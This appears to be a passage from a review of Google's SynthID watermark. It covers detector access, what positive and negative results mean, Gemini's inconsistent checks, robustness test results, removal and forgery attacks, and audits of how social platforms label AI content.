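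## Can people check for the watermark, and does it survive editing?

At the end of 2024, the review's cut-off, the public had no dedicated tool for checking a file for SynthID. Some Vertex AI customers could check images, and Google DeepMind's product page in mid-2024 described a beta toolkit that could scan images, audio, text and video.

By April 2025, people could check pictures indirectly. In *A fact checker's guide to spotting if something is AI*, the British fact-checking charity Full Fact described putting a suspicious picture through Google's reverse image search and finding the words "Made with Google AI" in the "about" section, where few people would have known to look.

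### From a waitlist to an open website

On 20 May 2025, Google announced a web portal that would scan an uploaded file and highlight the parts most likely to carry the watermark (Kohli, *SynthID Detector*, 2025). Early testers got access first, while journalists, media professionals and researchers could join a waitlist. The waitlist lasted more than a year, and in November 2025 Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Watermarking* (2025) still described access as limited to approved applicants.

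Most people got access through Google's other products instead. According to PPC Land, Google added checking to the Gemini app in late 2025 and extended it to video on 18 December. Tarre (2026) reported in *Google expands AI content checks across Search & Chrome* that Google extended checking to Search and Chrome in May 2026. By then, people had used the check in Gemini 50 million times. Gemini users have to sign in, and the app also reads Content Credentials, according to Google's *Verify AI-generated images, videos, and audio*.

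Google opened the portal to everyone on 7 October 2026, more than three years after the pledge. *We're making it easier to identify AI-generated content globally* (Kohli, 2026) presented it as a standalone way to check for content from Google and its partners. It improved on Gemini, which recognised only Google's own marks. Users need a Google, Apple or OpenAI account, and a Google representative told Simons that there was no other way to get access.

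*Google's SynthID Detector gains public access and covers 4 companies* (Rijo, 2026) lists 20 accepted file formats for images, video and audio. Google limits the number of checks per day and bans bulk checking by software. It deletes uploads after returning the results but keeps a signature of each file for 24 hours.

Limits on access to the detector have a security purpose. An attacker with unlimited access can keep checking whether an attempt to remove the watermark has worked, so Gowal and colleagues list restrictions on detector queries among their possible defences. Wider access makes the watermark more useful to the public but somewhat easier to attack.

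People still can't run the detector on their own computers, a limitation PPC Land pointed out before the launch. They have to send a picture to Google to check it, which could be a problem for a journalist with a confidential photograph.

People still need several detectors, because Meta and TikTok have separate ones for their own content. The EU code of practice that Google signed sets a deadline of 2 February 2027 for making detection work across different watermarks.

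### What a result means

The portal reports only whether it detected a watermark. According to Rijo, Google says in the portal's FAQ that an AI-made file may produce a negative result because it came from a model that doesn't use SynthID or because heavy editing damaged the watermark.

A negative SynthID result can't show that a picture is genuine. Suppose a fact-checker receives 100 suspicious pictures, 50 real and 50 AI-made, and 20 of the AI-made ones carry SynthID. Even a perfect SynthID detector would find only those 20, and 30 of the remaining 80 pictures would still be AI-made. The real proportions are unknown and will vary between newsrooms.

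A positive result is much more informative than a negative one. In July 2026, a fake photograph of Senator Mitch McConnell in a hospital bed spread widely before fact-checkers at Snopes found SynthID in it, according to eWeek's *Google SynthID Helped Expose a Viral McConnell Deepfake* (2026). But Google told Full Fact that the mark can't show whether AI created a whole picture or only modified an existing one. A real photograph with a background tidied by a Google tool could therefore get the same result as an invented scene.

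False alarms also happen, although Google calls them very rare. On 21 October 2026, two weeks after the portal opened to everyone, Full Fact (2026) reported that Google's detector had described five images shared by politicians as "made or edited" with AI. The people who posted the images denied this. They could be wrong, since a colleague could have edited a picture without telling them, but Google updated the detector after the investigation, which suggests that it found something to fix. Such mistakes are particularly harmful because they give people a reason to dismiss real evidence.

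### Wrong answers from the chatbot

Some of the worst results have come from asking Gemini. In January 2026, the White House posted a picture of the activist Nekima Levy Armstrong crying during her arrest. The Intercept's *Google's AI Detection Tool Can't Decide* (2026) describes three attempts to check the picture with Gemini. The first answer cited SynthID as evidence that Google's AI had altered the picture. The second called it authentic and didn't mention SynthID. The third cited SynthID as evidence that Google's AI had not made it.

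The second answer was wrong whether or not the picture had a watermark, since the White House didn't dispute that it had posted a doctored picture. The other two are harder to judge. The Intercept had no independent way to look for the watermark, so it couldn't tell whether the first answer was a false alarm or the third had missed a real mark. Google's staff couldn't reproduce the first result and never explained the discrepancy.

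Schenk (2026), in *Warning*, found a more specific fault six months later. He co-founded the fact-checking site Lead Stories. He made a picture and a video with Gemini, and took a real photograph and video. In each of four chats, he uploaded one file, asked about SynthID, then uploaded another and asked again. Each time, Gemini repeated its answer about the first file. A real photograph could therefore appear to be AI-made just because someone had checked an AI picture earlier in the same chat. Google said on 16 July that it had fixed the problem worldwide, and Lead Stories' tests appeared to confirm this.

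The problem in Schenk's tests was probably the connection between the detector and the chatbot, and the tests don't show a weakness in the watermark. The likely connection problem is a good reason to prefer the separate portal, but for most of 2026 Google sent members of the public to Gemini to check files.

### Google makes the visible mark optional

An invisible watermark helps only people who think to check for it. Google had also put visible marks on AI content. Users can now remove those, according to *Google will now allow users to remove visible watermarks from AI content* (Bonk, 14 August 2026), but the invisible SynthID mark stays.

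Dropping the visible badge probably makes little difference to determined deceivers, because they could already remove it with ordinary editing tools. It matters more when people share AI pictures without meaning to fool anyone. Their viewers used to see a warning automatically, but now they may have to be suspicious enough to check. The pledge doesn't require a visible mark, so Google didn't break its wording, but the change makes it harder for users to understand what they are looking at.

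### How well the mark survives ordinary editing

Researchers measure a detector's accuracy by its true positive rate, the share of marked files it recognises, and its false positive rate, the share of unmarked files it wrongly flags. Google can catch more marked files by accepting weaker signals, but the detector will then flag more unmarked files too. A detection rate therefore means little without the false positive rate.

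A false positive rate of 1% is far too high for checking billions of files. Suppose a platform scans a billion pictures, of which 10 million carry the watermark. At 1%, the detector would wrongly flag 9.9 million of the 990 million unmarked pictures, so about half of its positive results would be wrong. At 0.1%, it would wrongly flag 990,000, and roughly nine out of ten positive results would be right. Gowal and colleagues aim for rates far below 1% because they expect detectors to check most of the content people share online.

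For their own test, they compared SynthID-O with seven other watermarks. They watermarked 10,000 photographs from ImageNet, a standard research collection, and applied 30 kinds of edit, including colour changes, compression, added text, cropping, rotation and combinations of edits. They set each detector's threshold to give a false positive rate of 0.1%, averaged across the edits at full strength.

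| Edits | SynthID-O: marked pictures detected | Best competing method |
|---|---|---|
| None | 100% | 100% |
| All edits, random strength | 99.98% | 90.62% |
| All edits, full strength | 99.72% | 83.37% |
| Spatial edits such as cropping, full strength | 99.97% | 76.04% |
| Added noise, full strength | 99.96% | 100% |
| Combined edits, full strength | 98.06% | 55.96% |

Across all edits at full strength, SynthID-O missed about 3 marked pictures in 1,000, while the next best method missed 166. Combined edits were the hardest, and SynthID-O's lead was largest on them. Three competitors did slightly better against noise. One of them, StegaStamp, also left the most visible flaws in pictures.

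The results are impressive, but Google ran the test itself, on the partner version, not the one in its own products. The test also covers only images, not the audio half of the pledge. "Full strength" means the most extreme setting of each edit, which isn't always the most damaging. Gowal and colleagues make this point about other people's tests, noting that a small rotation can disrupt a neural network more than a quarter turn. Their results at random strengths partly reduce this concern.

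The hidden message is more fragile than the mark itself. After combined edits at full strength, the decoder read 89.46% of the message's bits correctly, or about 14 errors in a 136-bit message. The test used no error correction, so a real system could do better by storing the same information more than once. Still, a detector might recognise a heavily edited picture as marked without reading the identifier that the pledge calls for.

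### Outside tests and deliberate removal

Independent evidence is scarcer and less favorable. EBU (2026), an overview of AI detectors by the European Broadcasting Union, reports that SynthID's detector failed to detect a Google AI picture after someone photographed it on a screen. One failure doesn't give a failure rate, but it is relevant to everyday use because people do photograph screens. The same overview describes a Reuters analysis from July 2026 in which Meta's detector missed some of Meta's own images after cropping. Cropping had almost no effect on SynthID-O in Google's test, but the two experiments were very different.

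Watermarks are also harder to protect from deliberate attacks than from ordinary editing. Someone trying to remove a watermark can succeed, and Gowal and colleagues accept that perfect security is impossible. They tried to make the most important attacks difficult and expensive, and focused on attackers who can't see inside the system.

The most direct public challenge came in March 2026 from Alosh Denny, who analysed roughly 123,000 Gemini images. According to PPC Land, Denny reported weakening the watermark's signal without visibly damaging the images, and found that the same weakness could let someone forge the watermark. Nobody had independently replicated Denny's measurements, and a weaker signal doesn't by itself prove that Google's detector would miss the watermark. Google had not published a response by September.

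Forgery may be the more serious threat, because a forged mark could make a genuine photograph look fake. Gowal and colleagues suggest also checking pictures against stored fingerprints of the ones Google's models have made, since a genuine photograph with a forged mark would match none of them. They say they explored combining the two checks, but they don't say whether the public detector does so.

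Other companies' detectors have problems too. In August 2026, the news site Indicator found detectors for six of thirteen AI companies and fooled all but one of those detectors. Google now tells users of its portal that no signal is completely robust and that they should collect more than one piece of evidence before deciding.

### Do platforms tell viewers?

Most people scrolling through videos will never upload one to a detector, so they depend on the platform to read the watermark or metadata and display a label. The pledge doesn't require platforms to do this, but without a label, few viewers will know that a video is marked.

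In October 2025, Indicator reported the results of a test in which it published 516 posts with AI images and videos on Instagram, LinkedIn, Pinterest, TikTok and YouTube. The platforms correctly labelled only 169, or about a third. Pinterest had the highest rate for AI images, at 55%. Google and Meta regularly failed to label content from their own generators. Google didn't respond to the journalists' questions.

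The results had improved by March 2026. For Indicator's *AI labeling is still very much a work in progress*, a journalist made more than 200 images and videos with tools from Google, Meta and OpenAI and posted them on the same five platforms:

| Platform | Share labelled in March 2026 |
|---|---|
| LinkedIn | 67% |
| Pinterest | 67% |
| YouTube | About 50% |
| TikTok | About one third |
| Instagram | 14% of images (15 of 105) |

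Google is responsible for YouTube's result, but YouTube's missed labels didn't all have the same cause. *AI disclosure on social media*, in which the news industry standards body IPTC summarises the audit, notes that YouTube correctly labelled all the OpenAI content. YouTube, LinkedIn and TikTok all missed some Meta AI images. Meta didn't seem to be attaching Content Credentials to its files, so it is partly to blame for those misses.

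Google also affects other platforms' results because it makes content that they have to label. Indicator found that Google was attaching C2PA metadata more consistently than in October, which implies that some of its earlier files lacked it. SynthID was in principle a backup, but outside platforms had little access to a detector at the time. Google did not preview a detection service for businesses until May 2026, with Snap among the testers. Meta is mostly responsible for Instagram's poor result, since Instagram labelled even fewer AI images than platforms that had the same difficulty reading SynthID.

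YouTube has since begun labeling AI-generated videos whether or not the creator discloses the use of AI, according to The Next Web's *YouTube will now automatically label AI-generated videos*. PPC Land reports that SynthID and C2PA signals now trigger a label that the uploader can't change. The March audit came before this change, so its figure of about 50% may understate what YouTube labels now.
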